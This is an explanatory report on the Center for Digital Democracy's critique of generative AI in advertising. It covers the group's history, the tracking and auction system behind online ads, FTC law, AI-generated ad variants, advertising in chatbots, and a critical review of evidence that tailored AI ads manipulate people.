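# The Center for Digital Democracy's Critique of Generative AI in Advertising and Marketing

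## The Center for Digital Democracy and the advertising system it criticizes

The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) is a small research and advocacy organization in Washington, D.C., that campaigns on online privacy and digital advertising. In 2023 and 2024, its staff argued that companies were adding generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data) to an advertising business that already depended on tracking people, and that the combination would make ads more manipulative. This argument extended positions that CDD had held for two decades. The staff directed most of their demands at Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

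### History, people and funding

CDD grew out of the Center for Media Education (CME), which Jeff Chester and Kathryn Montgomery founded in the early 1990s, when the web was just beginning to carry advertising. Montgomery says in *Grappling with digital food and beverage marketing to youth* (2025), an episode of Duke University's podcast The Leading Voices in Food, that the industry was already calling its youngest audience "Cyber Tots" in the mid-1990s. In 1996 CME filed a complaint about the threat that online marketing posed to children's privacy, and in 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law restricts what commercial websites and apps aimed at children under 13 may collect without a parent's consent. It does not cover teenagers, and much of CDD's later work has tried to close that gap.

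CDD's staff claim a large share of the credit for the law. Chester wrote in *Protecting Children and Teens from Unfair and Deceptive Marketing, including Stealth Advertising*, comments sent to the FTC in July 2022, that the 1996 complaint "spurred the passage" of COPPA. In *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing*, Chester (2026) called the organization "largely responsible" for its enactment. The speakers' biographies on the Duke podcast also credit CME with leading the national campaign. All of these accounts come from the campaigners' side.

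The Center for Digital Democracy (2025) says it was founded in 2001. The podcast's biography of Chester gives the year as 1991, treating CDD as CME under a new name.

Chester, the executive director, is a former investigative reporter and filmmaker who also trained in social work. In *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview, Gordon said Chester had advocated for privacy in Washington for 25 years. Chester specializes in the advertising business, which he studies largely through trade publications and companies' sales material. Montgomery, the research director, is a media scholar who taught at American University from 2003 to 2018 and then joined CDD full time. She told the podcast's host that researchers can assess the effects of food marketing systematically, but that she does not think they can be neutral about the need to improve young people's health. Katharina Kopp, the deputy director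 and director of policy, handles legislation and regulation, and most of CDD's statements on bills in Congress carry her name.

CDD discloses little about its funding in these publications. It says the Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment partly funded its 2023 work on streaming video and its 2026 project on commercial AI and young people, but it does not say how much the foundation gave.

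### How an online ad reaches a person

When a corn chip company wants to reach teenagers, such as a 15-year-old watching videos on a phone after school, most of the work happens before the ad appears.

It starts with data collection. The video app records what the teenager watches and for how long. The phone supplies a device identifier and perhaps a location. A smart TV may recognize the programs on its screen, and a parent's supermarket loyalty card links the household to its purchases. In late 2023, the Center for Digital Democracy quoted the supermarket chain Kroger's data company, 84.51°, as advertising data from more than 62 million households.

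Companies then join these records into a profile. An email address or a device number lets a firm conclude that the phone, the TV and the loyalty card belong to one household, and the industry calls the resulting map an identity graph. Software uses the profile to assign the teenager to segments, such as "household with teenagers" or "frequent snack buyer." As of March 2022, Disney offered advertisers more than 1,800 segments built from over 100,000 attributes, according to company figures that Chester passed on to the FTC. When a company knows little about a user, it can use cohort inference, which means grouping the user with similar people and making predictions about the user from how the group behaves.

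A marketing profile can describe someone without including their name. The host of The Leading Voices in Food asked Chester how much companies know about an 11-year-old girl in Wichita and a 13-year-old boy in Denver as individuals. Chester talked mostly about households. He said marketers know that young people live in a home, what the family streams and listens to, and how to reach them. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that companies keep a personal dossier on every child.

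The next step is placing the ad, which many websites and streaming services do through an automated auction. As the page loads, the seller of the ad space sends out a description of the slot and the viewer. Advertisers use software that compares this description with the audiences they want and submits bids, and the winner's ad appears within a fraction of a second. Large platforms run similar auctions internally with data they hold themselves, which the industry calls first-party advertising. Both kinds of automated buying are called "programmatic." The Center for Digital Democracy and its allies cited an industry estimate that programmatic buying delivered 90 percent of US display ads in 2022.

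Platforms sometimes withhold part of the profile. Meta said in 2026 that advertisers can target users it knows to be under 18 only by age and location. If Meta had their ages right, the chip maker could reach 15-year-olds in a given city but could not single out those who like chips.

The teenager then sees a particular message. Before generative AI, people at an agency typically made a limited number of versions, such as one with a gamer and one with a skateboarder, and software chose among them. After showing the ad, the advertiser can learn whether the teenager watched to the end or tapped it, and sometimes whether the household bought chips that week. A retailer that holds both advertising and sales records can connect the two, a practice known as closed-loop measurement. The results are added to the profile and used in the next auction.

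Choosing ads this way, from a record of what a person has done over time, is called behavioral advertising. Contextual advertising matches ads to the content on the screen. The chip maker buys space beside gaming videos, everyone who watches one sees the ad, and in principle nobody needs a record of the viewer. COPPA 2.0, a bill to extend COPPA's protections through age 16, would ban "individual-specific advertising" to children and teenagers but allow contextual ads, as Kopp explained in the Center for Digital Democracy's *CDD Urges the House to Promptly Markup HR 7890*.

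Kopp had already warned in a 2023 article that the line between contextual and behavioral advertising was blurring. Some firms that sold "contextual" ads also used the viewer's IP address and device data. Uber sold ads based on riders' destinations and suggested that this was contextual too. Other firms worked out which content a demographic group preferred and placed ads there, so that advertisers could reach the group without tracking its members across the web. Kopp concluded that contextual ads might become as harmful as behavioral ones. The examples are good evidence of what firms were offering but weaker evidence of harm, since the article's main illustration of harm, weight-loss ads beside material on eating disorders, was hypothetical.

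### The legal terms

"Commercial surveillance" is the FTC's name for the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people. The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) often uses the term, along with "surveillance advertising" and "surveillance marketing." All three imply disapproval, unlike the industry's word, "personalized," and they cover routine data-driven ads as well as abusive ones. The definition that CDD and its allies gave the FTC in 2022 covers data about "individuals or groups," which is broad enough to include cohort inference.

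The FTC's main power over these practices is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their choices. The FTC can apply Section 5 in a case against one company or write a rule for a whole industry, as it began to do for commercial surveillance in August 2022.

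Cases often end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding obligations and risks penalties if it breaks them. CDD writes most often about the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook, now Meta. The order requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product that uses consumer data, document its safeguards and obtain an independent assessment every two years. The FTC can therefore examine whether Meta complied with the order without first having to prove that a new practice is unfair, an option it lacks against a company that is not under such an order.

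### CDD's position before generative AI

CDD had settled most of its position before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. That summer, the FTC was preparing a workshop on "stealth" advertising to children, ads that children do not recognize as ads, such as an influencer's paid praise for a toy. In his July comments, Chester objected that much of the commercial internet operates by stealth, from product design to measurement, so an inquiry limited to disguised posts would miss most of the problem.

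Chester also rejected disclosure as a serious remedy. Research on how children understand advertising came largely from the television era, he wrote, while marketers now drew on biometrics, social relationships and emotional responses. One of his examples was MediaScience, a research firm that began as a Disney laboratory. It measured skin conductivity, heart rate and eye movements as people watched ads, and ran panels of children and teenagers. The candy company Mars used software that tracked viewers' attention to decide which version of an ad to run. McDonald's reported that young customers were asking for a meal promoted by the musician Travis Scott before the company had spent anything on paid media. A ban on targeted ads would not cover such a campaign. Chester wanted the FTC to go further and stop data-driven marketing to everyone under 18, end the role of sponsored influencers and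 write privacy rules for teenagers.

Chester had already raised AI in the July comments, writing that AI services were personalizing online content and automating advertising so that it could respond in real time. He also pointed to the growing role of "virtual" influencers, computer-generated personas that promote products on social media.

In November 2022 CDD and Fairplay, a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, led joint comments from twenty organizations in the FTC's commercial surveillance proceeding. The American Academy of Pediatrics and Public Citizen were among the signers. The groups used CDD's description of the industry to argue that targeted advertising to minors violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. They wrote that it injures minors by invading their privacy, drawing them toward harmful products, undermining their autonomy and perpetuating discrimination. They argued that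 the practice is unfair because families cannot avoid these injuries and no benefit outweighs them, and deceptive because companies leave out important facts about how they collect and use data. The groups proposed a rule against data-driven advertising to anyone under 18.

The Center for Digital Democracy and its co-signers gave about twenty pages to injury and only about one to the other two conditions combined. An opponent would surely challenge the argument on those two conditions, starting by pointing to the free services that advertising pays for.

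In a separate filing on 21 November 2022, CDD extended its complaint beyond children, listing medical conditions, including ADHD and lung cancer, that advertisers could select as audience segments. By then CDD was objecting to personalization, real-time automation, emotional testing and virtual influencers as features of the existing system. To show that generative AI adds a new problem, CDD has to identify something beyond these features.

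### The documents of 2023 and 2024

CDD's critique of generative AI in these years is spread across opinion articles, press statements, coalition letters, regulatory comments and one long report, and several of these documents mention generative AI only in passing or not at all. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Statement Regarding the FTC 6(b) Study on Data Practices of Social Media*, Kopp's response to an FTC study of social media and streaming companies, is typical. It refers once to an "inescapable matrix of AI applications" and once to companies "weaponizing AI," then asks for privacy legislation and a ban on ads targeted at teenagers.

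| Date | Author | Document | Subject, and the place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Chester | Article on Meta's virtual-reality marketing | Immersive ads aimed at teenagers; covers Meta's automated ad tool, Advantage+, and its plans for "AI agents" |
| 20 June 2023 | Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition that includes CDD | Letter to President Biden | Generative AI throughout, with no mention of advertising |
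| Mid-2023 | Chester | "Profits, Privacy and the Hollywood Strike" | Data collection by streaming services; two sentences on AI |
| Second half of 2023 | Kopp | "Is So-called Contextual Advertising the Cure to Surveillance-based 'Behavioral' Advertising?" | AI that analyzes content; nothing on generative AI |
| Late 2023 | CDD | Article on the Kroger–Albertsons merger | Supermarkets' customer data; AI tools in one clause |
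| 20 December 2023 | CDD and Fairplay | Statement on proposed changes to the COPPA rule | Children's data; AI as a growing means of targeting |
| 12 March 2024 | Eleven groups, including CDD | Comments to the FTC on the COPPA rule | Names AI chatbots among the emerging risks to children |
| 17 April 2024 | Kopp | Statement on the draft American Privacy Rights Act | Objects to an exemption for first-party advertising; nothing on generative AI |
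| Spring 2024 | Kopp | Explainer on COPPA 2.0 | The proposed ban on targeted ads to minors; nothing on AI |
| September 2024 | Kopp | Statement on the FTC's study of social media and streaming | Data practices; AI in passing |
| 7 October 2024 | Chester and Montgomery | *How TV Watches Us* | Connected TV, meaning television delivered over the internet; generative AI as one of several ad techniques |

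The June 2023 letter may not fully reflect CDD's views, because its signers came from the Norwegian Consumer Council and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and CDD is connected to it through membership in the coalition. Chester and Montgomery's television report links generative AI to advertising most directly. CDD sent letters about the report to the chairs of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission and to two California authorities on the day of its release. Kopp's *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a CDD report from June 2026, is devoted to AI in advertising to young people.

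On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI and said his administration would keep pressing Congress to ban targeted ads directed at children, according to Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*. CDD had asked for such a ban for years, so it is surprising that its consumer publications from that autumn include no statement on the order. Digiday quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a different organization with a similar name.

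## What CDD says generative AI adds to advertising

CDD's case against generative AI depends on what the technology adds to practices that CDD already opposed in 2022. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, the organization's fullest account of this, Kopp (2026) accepted that advertisers had used machine learning for years to choose audiences and measure results. She argued that generative AI differs because it also produces the ads themselves and conversations that can carry advertising. CDD's 2024 work dealt mainly with generated ads, and its staff turned to advertising in chatbots in 2025 and 2026.

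### Thousands of versions of one commercial

In a traditional television campaign, an agency films one or a few commercials, and every household watching a program sees the same one. With generative AI, an advertiser can turn one of those commercials, or a single product photograph, into versions with different backgrounds, voices or offers. A targeting system matches each version to a group of viewers, compares their responses and shows the more successful versions more often.

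Chester and Montgomery (2024) described this technique in *How TV Watches Us*, a 48-page report on connected TV. They wrote that generative AI could change an individual video stream by swapping the actors' clothing, the voiceover, the store location or the promotional code. The report is mostly about data collection, and the headline of TV Technology's article, *Center for Digital Democracy Report Cites CTV Privacy Dangers*, reflects that emphasis.

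Chester and Montgomery drew heavily on companies' sales pages, presentations to investors and advertisers, and the trade press. A sales page shows that a company offered a technique, but not how many advertisers bought it or whether it worked as promised. They attributed the claim about thousands of "hyper-targeted variations" to Experian, a data broker that supplies consumer data for television advertising and so has a reason to promote personalization. When CDD announced the report in *Streaming Television Industry Conducting Vast Surveillance of Viewers* (2024), it left out Experian and presented the claim as established fact. The examples are also fairly mild. An ad that names the nearest store is closer to localization than to psychological tailoring.

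The announcement also went beyond the evidence on product placement. Software can now find a blank wall or tabletop in a finished scene and add a brand's poster or bottle. CDD told reporters that companies were altering such placements "in real time." Amazon Web Services did make that claim in a case study about TripleLift, an ad-technology company. But NBCUniversal's streaming service Peacock, another TripleLift partner, described adding brands during post-production, before anyone watches the show. Chester and Montgomery predicted that generative AI "will further facilitate" placements that differ from one viewer to the next.

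Some of the generative AI in CDD's report helps place ads but doesn't create anything viewers see. In spring 2024, NBCUniversal told advertisers that it would use generative AI to analyze its programs and combine the results with its customer data to create 300 "emotion-based" audience segments. An operator of free streaming channels offered a tool that scores the emotion of a scene and places ads with a similar score beside it. These tools extend the older practice of sorting viewers and programs.

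The TV set supplies much of the data for that sorting. A smart TV uses automatic content recognition to capture images of what is on the screen, convert them into digital fingerprints and send these to a database that identifies the program. The TV maker can then link the program to the household. Samsung told advertisers that its system covers broadcast television, commercials, video games and on-demand video. It can also determine whether a household watches in English or Spanish and which devices are connected to the set. Companies that use content recognition say viewers have opted in. Chester and Montgomery replied that the request for consent is bundled into the setup of a new TV, without a full explanation.

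NBCUniversal claimed to have data on more than 200 million adults and 90 million households, with more than 3,000 behavioral attributes. Disney claimed 110 million households and 260 million devices. Both companies made these claims to advertisers, who pay for reach, and the figures don't measure how accurate the profiles are. Disney also said that one of its targeting systems prevents the creation of "persistent profiles." Chester and Montgomery were unpersuaded because the system's purpose is still to prompt specific actions from individuals.

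### What Google, Meta and the agencies automate

Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ automated ad campaigns before they generated ads. An advertiser supplied a goal, a budget and some text and images, and the platform decided who would see which combination and where. In October 2023, Meta began offering advertisers tools that create backgrounds, extend an image to fit other formats and write alternative versions of an ad's text. In November, Google began letting US advertisers generate text and images inside Performance Max. TikTok launched a comparable automated product, Smart+, in October 2024.

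The platforms also needed a faster way to choose among so many versions. In late 2024 Meta began introducing Andromeda, a system that matches versions of an ad with users in real time. Agencies told the trade press that they had gone from a handful of versions per campaign to a thousand or more. In November 2025 Meta's engineers described another model, GEM, that predicts which ad a person is most likely to respond to.

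According to Kopp, Advantage+ now generates and tests text, images and video, dubs ads into other languages and composes background music. It can make different images for "value-seekers" and "style-driven" buyers. Performance Max assembles ads for Google Search, YouTube and other websites, and treats the advertiser's description of its audience as a suggestion. Amazon's tools turn one product image into a video with several scenes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta aimed to automate the whole process by the end of 2026, so advertisers would need to provide only a product image, a goal and a budget.

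The agency groups are building similar systems. In January 2026 the Japanese group Dentsu launched Generative Audiences, which combines consumer records with AI inferences to simulate groups of customers, then passes the results to its ad buyers. Other firms sell simulated consumers on whom a brand can test an ad before releasing it. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and two other universities, AI agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Kopp warns that marketers could refine ads on simulated teenagers without the ethical review that a study of real teenagers would require, but she gives no example of a company doing this.

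The snack company Mondelez has run the clearest example of a generated ad that varies by audience, an eight-second video for Milka chocolate in which the background changes depending on the consumer. Mondelez invested more than $40 million in the system behind it, which it developed with the agency group Publicis and the consultancy Accenture. An animation like this used to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Mondelez expects the system to cut the cost of producing marketing content by 30 to 50 percent. Such savings would give companies a reason to adopt the technology even if personalizing ads did not increase sales.

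Kopp describes the result as advertising that AI computes "per person, per moment," but her examples support a more limited claim. Meta's image tool addresses types of buyer, and Mondelez has described changing an ad's background. In both cases, the software makes versions for groups and a delivery system selects who sees each one. This is still a substantial change from 2022, when people had to make every version. The use of AI has also spread quickly. In a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, 83 percent of advertising executives said in early 2026 that their companies used AI in creative work, up from 60 percent in 2024.

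Kopp also argues that the way Advantage+ and Performance Max pick ads for people "functions as susceptibility assessment regardless of what the platform calls it." This is partly right, since the systems rank people by their likely response. But someone who was already going to buy a pair of shoes will also rank highly, so a high rank doesn't show that an ad can sway that person. Kopp's argument is stronger for a measurement system that Meta launched in April 2025, which estimates the sales that an ad caused. A platform that optimizes for those sales is looking for people whose behavior the ad changes.

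Kopp also worries that automated delivery can find teenagers whom no advertiser has selected. In July 2024, TikTok stopped advertisers from using personalized targeting to reach US teenagers. Kopp argues that the rule restricts the advertiser's controls but still lets the delivery system favor whoever responds most, including teenagers. Her best evidence is indirect. Researchers who placed job, housing and college ads on Meta's platforms with neutral settings found that the delivery system skewed who saw them by race or gender. The same could happen with age, but those studies did not test it, and Kopp cites no audit of TikTok's ads to teenagers.

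### Synthetic influencers

CDD has written little about synthetic influencers. Chester raised them with the FTC in July 2022, before generative AI made them cheaper to produce. Kopp discussed them briefly in her report four years later.

Kopp's main example of a virtual influencer is Aitana López, a realistic AI-generated woman created by an agency in Barcelona. López has several hundred thousand followers on Instagram and has promoted Brandy Melville Spain, a clothing label that markets to teenage girls. Kopp writes that the market for virtual influencers will grow more than sixfold, from $6.06 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2030. The two figures come from different research firms, so the growth rate is unreliable.

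Kopp argues that a synthetic influencer leaves no human endorser to disclose a payment, and that rules written for human speakers "do not map cleanly" onto one. The FTC had already addressed part of this problem in June 2023, when it revised its Endorsement Guides to define an endorser as a party that is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution. A computer-generated woman who recommends jeans appears to be an individual, and the brand that pays for the post is itself responsible for disclosing the connection. Under the guides, an endorsement should also reflect honest experience, which a synthetic persona cannot have.

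The guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 and carry no penalties of their own. A 14-year-old can also learn from a "paid partnership" label that someone paid for the post, but not that the woman in the picture does not exist. Kopp's objection is therefore strongest on enforcement and on what young viewers understand.

Brands have also begun to use characters that converse with people. In late 2024, more than a million people in 43 markets chatted with Coca-Cola's AI Santa Claus, which used their holiday memories to create branded snow globes. Coca-Cola's terms set a minimum age of 13, but Coca-Cola and Microsoft promoted the campaign by describing "kids giggling." In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, using Google's Gemini model to generate his replies, and players got him to swear within hours.

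### Advertising in chatbots

CDD released *The Persuasion Pipeline*, dated June 2026, on 13 August. Kopp regards conversation as the most novel mechanism in the report because a chatbot can react to an objection. If a teenager says a moisturizer is too expensive, the chatbot can suggest a smaller bottle.

A chatbot's language model usually retains nothing between messages. Each time the user writes, the application sends the model the new message with the recent conversation, any saved facts about the user and the company's instructions. The model can therefore tailor its reply to a worry the user mentioned a minute ago, even if the company never adds that worry to a profile. Kopp emphasizes this because privacy rights such as access and deletion apply to stored records.

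A company can place a labeled ad beside or below the AI's answer, as a search engine does, or let an advertiser influence the answer itself. Kopp acknowledges that most of the formats the major AI platforms have disclosed are labeled ads. Her best example of paid influence on an answer is "Sponsored Prompt Ads," which Walmart began testing in its shopping assistant, Sparky, in late 2025. If a shopper wants protein powder, Sparky can suggest a brand that has paid for the mention and offer to add the product to the cart.

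Between April and June 2026, Kopp surveyed nine companies. She counts seven as "confirmed or likely" to show ads in AI chats, use the chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. The table breaks this total down by practice and strength of evidence.

| Company | What Kopp reports, as of June 2026 | Strength of the finding | Stated limit on ads to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads below ChatGPT's answers for users of the free and Go plans | Confirmed | During its test, no ads for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be |
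| Meta | No ads in Meta AI chats; uses the chats to target ads elsewhere | Confirmed | Targeting by age and location only, for users it identifies as under 18 |
| Google | No ads in the Gemini app; ads in its AI search products | Ads in AI search confirmed; use of Gemini chats for targeting "unclear / likely" | No specific disclosure on teenagers' Gemini chats and advertising |
| Microsoft | Identifiable ads in Copilot | Described as current practice | No personalized ads on minors' accounts; other ads may appear |
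| Amazon | Labeled sponsored results in Alexa for Shopping | Described as current practice | No AI-specific limit, by Kopp's count |
| Snap | Ads in My AI chats; sponsored chat agents announced in April 2026 | Described as current practice | No AI-specific limit, by Kopp's count |
| xAI | Included in the seven, with no ad product described in the chapter on chatbots | "Confirmed or likely" | No AI-specific limit, by Kopp's count |

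The other two companies are TikTok, which has no standalone chatbot, and Anthropic, which has committed to remaining free of ads. Kopp discloses that she used Anthropic's model Claude to find sources and draft parts of the report, and says she read every cited source herself. The disclosure matters because Anthropic comes out best in the survey.

OpenAI has shown how quickly a company can build an advertising business around a chatbot. It introduced ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and within about six weeks it was earning revenue from them at an annual rate of more than $100 million. At first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, but by May OpenAI had dropped the minimum and opened a self-service system.

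OpenAI has promised not to show ads to minors, but only during its ad test, and it identifies minors partly with software that estimates a user's age from behavior. Kopp notes that nobody outside the company has verified the software's accuracy. Google told reporters in December 2025 that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but by spring 2026 its executives were no longer ruling them out.

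Limits on ads do not stop brands from paying specialists to shape web pages so that chatbots will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization. "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization," a 2024 conference paper, found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could raise its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40 percent. A teenager who asks a chatbot which sneakers to buy may get an answer that a brand has influenced, even on a service that shows no ads.

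### One teenager's chat through the six layers

Kopp divides AI advertising into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, creative generation, interaction and measurement. She opens with Rose Amber, an AI adviser that the cosmetics company Fenty Beauty launched on WhatsApp in April 2026. A 15-year-old might ask Rose Amber how to cover her acne before a school dance.

The system collects data through her question, in which she volunteers a skin problem and an upcoming event that an ad tracker would have had to guess from her browsing. In the profiling layer, it might infer that she is young, anxious about her appearance and likely to buy soon. It could infer this from patterns in other customers' messages, without any earlier record of her. For targeting, it selects a concealer from Fenty's catalog.

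The creative layer produces a reply written for the shopper, with short videos from creators and reviews from fans. Interaction begins when she asks whether the concealer will look heavy and Rose Amber reassures her. Fenty wants the exchange to feel "like a text from a friend." The chat ends with a link to Fenty's website. If she buys the concealer through that link, Fenty could measure which reply led to the sale and adjust later conversations accordingly.

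Kopp documents the tailored recommendations, the videos and the link, but the inferences about the girl's mood and the reuse of her purchase are only things such a system could do. Kopp also calls the chat a "targeting signal" for Meta, which owns WhatsApp. However, Meta's policy covers conversations with its own AI tools, and Kopp does not show that it extends to an adviser run by another brand. Even if it does, Meta's limits on targeting minors should keep the question about acne from affecting the ads the girl sees on Instagram, unless she gave a false birth date when she signed up and Meta has not noticed.

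## The argument that these ads manipulate people, and the evidence for it

CDD's most serious charge is that AI advertising manipulates people. Its staff have not set the argument out formally, but it depends on four claims:

1. Advertising systems can detect what moves a person.
2. Generative AI can produce a message to match.
3. The person cannot recognize the influence, or cannot resist it.
4. The seller gains at the person's expense.

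If tailored ads were no more persuasive than other ads, or if the people who responded to them were better off, CDD's only remaining objection would be about privacy.

### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Following the scholars Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, Kopp defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's ability to decide, often by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. Persuasion offers reasons or appeals that people can see and weigh, and deception makes them believe something false. An ad can therefore manipulate someone without containing a false statement.

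A personalized ad isn't necessarily manipulative. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes an AI-generated video for a customer who had bought eco-friendly dishwashing liquid. A digital copy of the brand's spokesperson greets her by name and asks whether she has seen the store's new cleaning sheets. The retailer used her purchase history, but she can tell who is selling what, and she can ignore the ad.

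A diet ad beside an article about eating disorders is a harder case. A reader with an eating disorder can see that it is an ad, and everything in it may be true, but the reader cannot see why it is there. If software placed it there because it had learned that such readers click, the ad exploits a weakness and fits the definition. An ad placed by a simple keyword match could do the same harm, but it is less clear that anyone manipulated the reader. Whether the ad fits the definition therefore depends on how a company chose it, which outsiders can rarely find out.

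### Manipulation without a personal profile

The diet ad comes from *Is So-Called Contextual Advertising the Cure to Surveillance-Based "Behavioral" Advertising?* (Kopp, 2023), which separates the objection that behavioral advertising invades privacy from the objection that it exploits people's vulnerabilities. Contextual advertising is meant to fix the privacy problem, but Kopp argued that it still allows the exploitation. Software could now analyze a page's images, sound and emotional tone as well as its keywords, so an advertiser could reach people in a particular mood without knowing who they were. She wrote that advertisers need only "track the content that will deliver the relevant audience."

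Cohort inference makes this more precise. Permutive, an ad-technology company, offered to study users who had consented to tracking and find which content a given group of them engaged with more than the site's average visitor did. Advertisers could then buy space beside that content. Everyone else who read it, including people who never agreed to tracking, would see ads chosen with the group's data.

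In this 2023 example, the group's data determined where an ad appeared. Kopp's 2026 report extends the argument to systems that use patterns learned from millions of other people to classify someone during an interaction, and then shape the message itself.

Her examples include Peak Points, a YouTube feature announced in May 2025. It uses Google's Gemini model to analyze a video's frames and transcript, find the moments of greatest engagement and place ads there. Another is Seedtag, an ad-technology company that classifies web pages by topic, emotional tone and the reader's likely intention to buy. Seedtag reported that its placements produced 3.5 times as much "neural engagement," measured from brain activity, as non-contextual ads. That comparison cannot show whether matching an ad to a page's emotional tone works better than matching it to the topic, or whether the placements led to more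 purchases.

Kopp's reasoning is sound in principle, since a salesperson can exploit a stranger's obvious distress without knowing their name. Others also doubt that contextual advertising is automatically safe. *The wrong question in the online advertising privacy debate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the assumption that personalized ads are bad and contextual ones good. But Kopp has little independent evidence that contextual systems successfully exploit people's emotions.

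There is better evidence that software can detect emotions in a chat. Researchers affiliated with OpenAI built 25 automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness and emotional dependence. While monitoring users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that more than a million users a week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Kopp does not show that OpenAI uses these signals to sell ads.

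### The harms listed in 2026

Kopp divides the harms to young people into those caused by the data companies hold and those caused by what AI systems do during an interaction. She argues that companies turn private disclosures into commercial data, and that their systems discriminate even when nobody intends it. During interactions, the systems use children's trust to manipulate them, exploit their emotions, disguise advertising and tie their developing sense of identity to brands. She adds that commerce is saturating childhood and weakening young people's capacity for independent choice.

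She argues that these harms affect communities of color most. In 2017, Black children saw 86 percent more food ads than white children, and Black teenagers saw 119 percent more than white teenagers. In a study of mental-health conversations, GPT-4's replies showed 2 to 15 percent less empathy toward Black users. Black teenagers are twice as likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. These findings give good reason to expect unequal effects, but the food-ad figures predate generative advertising and the empathy study did not involve ads.

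Other items on the list also go beyond advertising. The most serious is the suicide of teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots, and Kopp acknowledges that harms like these appeared before advertising-supported AI was fully in operation. She also says emotional exploitation is "built into how the model works," citing Anthropic's finding that emotion-like patterns inside one of its models affect the model's replies. That research did not test advertising, and a model can respond warmly without being used to sell anything.

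### How much tailoring adds

Kopp states that every persuasion experiment in the literature used adults. The experiments below can test whether tailored ads work, but they are only indirect evidence about children.

Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor tested the Indian retailer's videos in a field experiment, randomly assigning 21,328 of its customers to receive a personalized AI video, a personalized image or a generic video on WhatsApp. The personalized video's click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's. (Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, gives these differences as percentages, which would usually mean a much smaller effect.) Even the generic video beat the personalized image by about three points, so some of the personalized video's advantage over the image probably came from using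 video.

Each customer saw only one ad, so the novelty of a video that greets people by name may explain part of the result. The main measure was clicks, which don't always lead to sales. The retailer's marketing staff controlled the messages and used AI only to produce the videos. The experiment supports the claim that AI makes effective personalized video affordable, but it did not test whether AI can determine what will persuade a particular person.

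Experiments with written messages have found smaller gains. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short charity appeals written by people and by GPT-4.5. They sorted American adults into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, so this is a fairly direct test of cohort targeting. In the first experiment (658 participants), appeals tailored to the reader's group raised no more money than generic ones. In the second (642 participants), people gave an average of 13.7 percent of a ten-cent bonus to each tailored appeal and 11.1 percent to each generic one, a small effect (d = 0.12). Participants found an appeal less persuasive than a generic one when the AI had tailored it to the wrong kind of person. An advertiser that misjudges a cohort may therefore do worse than one that does not tailor its ads.

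*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to CDD's concern about vulnerability. In the study, 400 American adults saw one-line phone ads written for people who score high on openness to experience or on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety. People high in openness gave the AI-written "openness" ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. The AI's "neuroticism" ad did not work better on anxious people, whose intention to buy was lower than other people's (3.77 against 4.15), although the difference was not statistically significant. The model was GPT-3.5, now very old, and its instructions were a single sentence, so a modern system might do better.

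In the largest study, which concerns politics, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Giving a model information about the user moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. A conversation was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which suggests that deception is at least as much of a danger as the exploitation of personal weaknesses.

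In its October 2024 television report, the Center for Digital Democracy warned that streaming services could unleash "millions of personalized, manipulative and highly targeted political ads." Hackenburg and colleagues tested chats rather than television ads, but their results give little reason to think that personalization would be what made such ads effective.

Kopp cites an experiment in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human debaters when given basic facts about its opponent. She notes that without those facts its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. She also cites *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) on how persuasive these models can be, but only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalized the messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring as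 mixed. It also cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Tailoring therefore seems to add little on average. But an average can hide a large effect on a few susceptible people, the group CDD worries about most, and none of these experiments was designed to study them.

### Whether people notice

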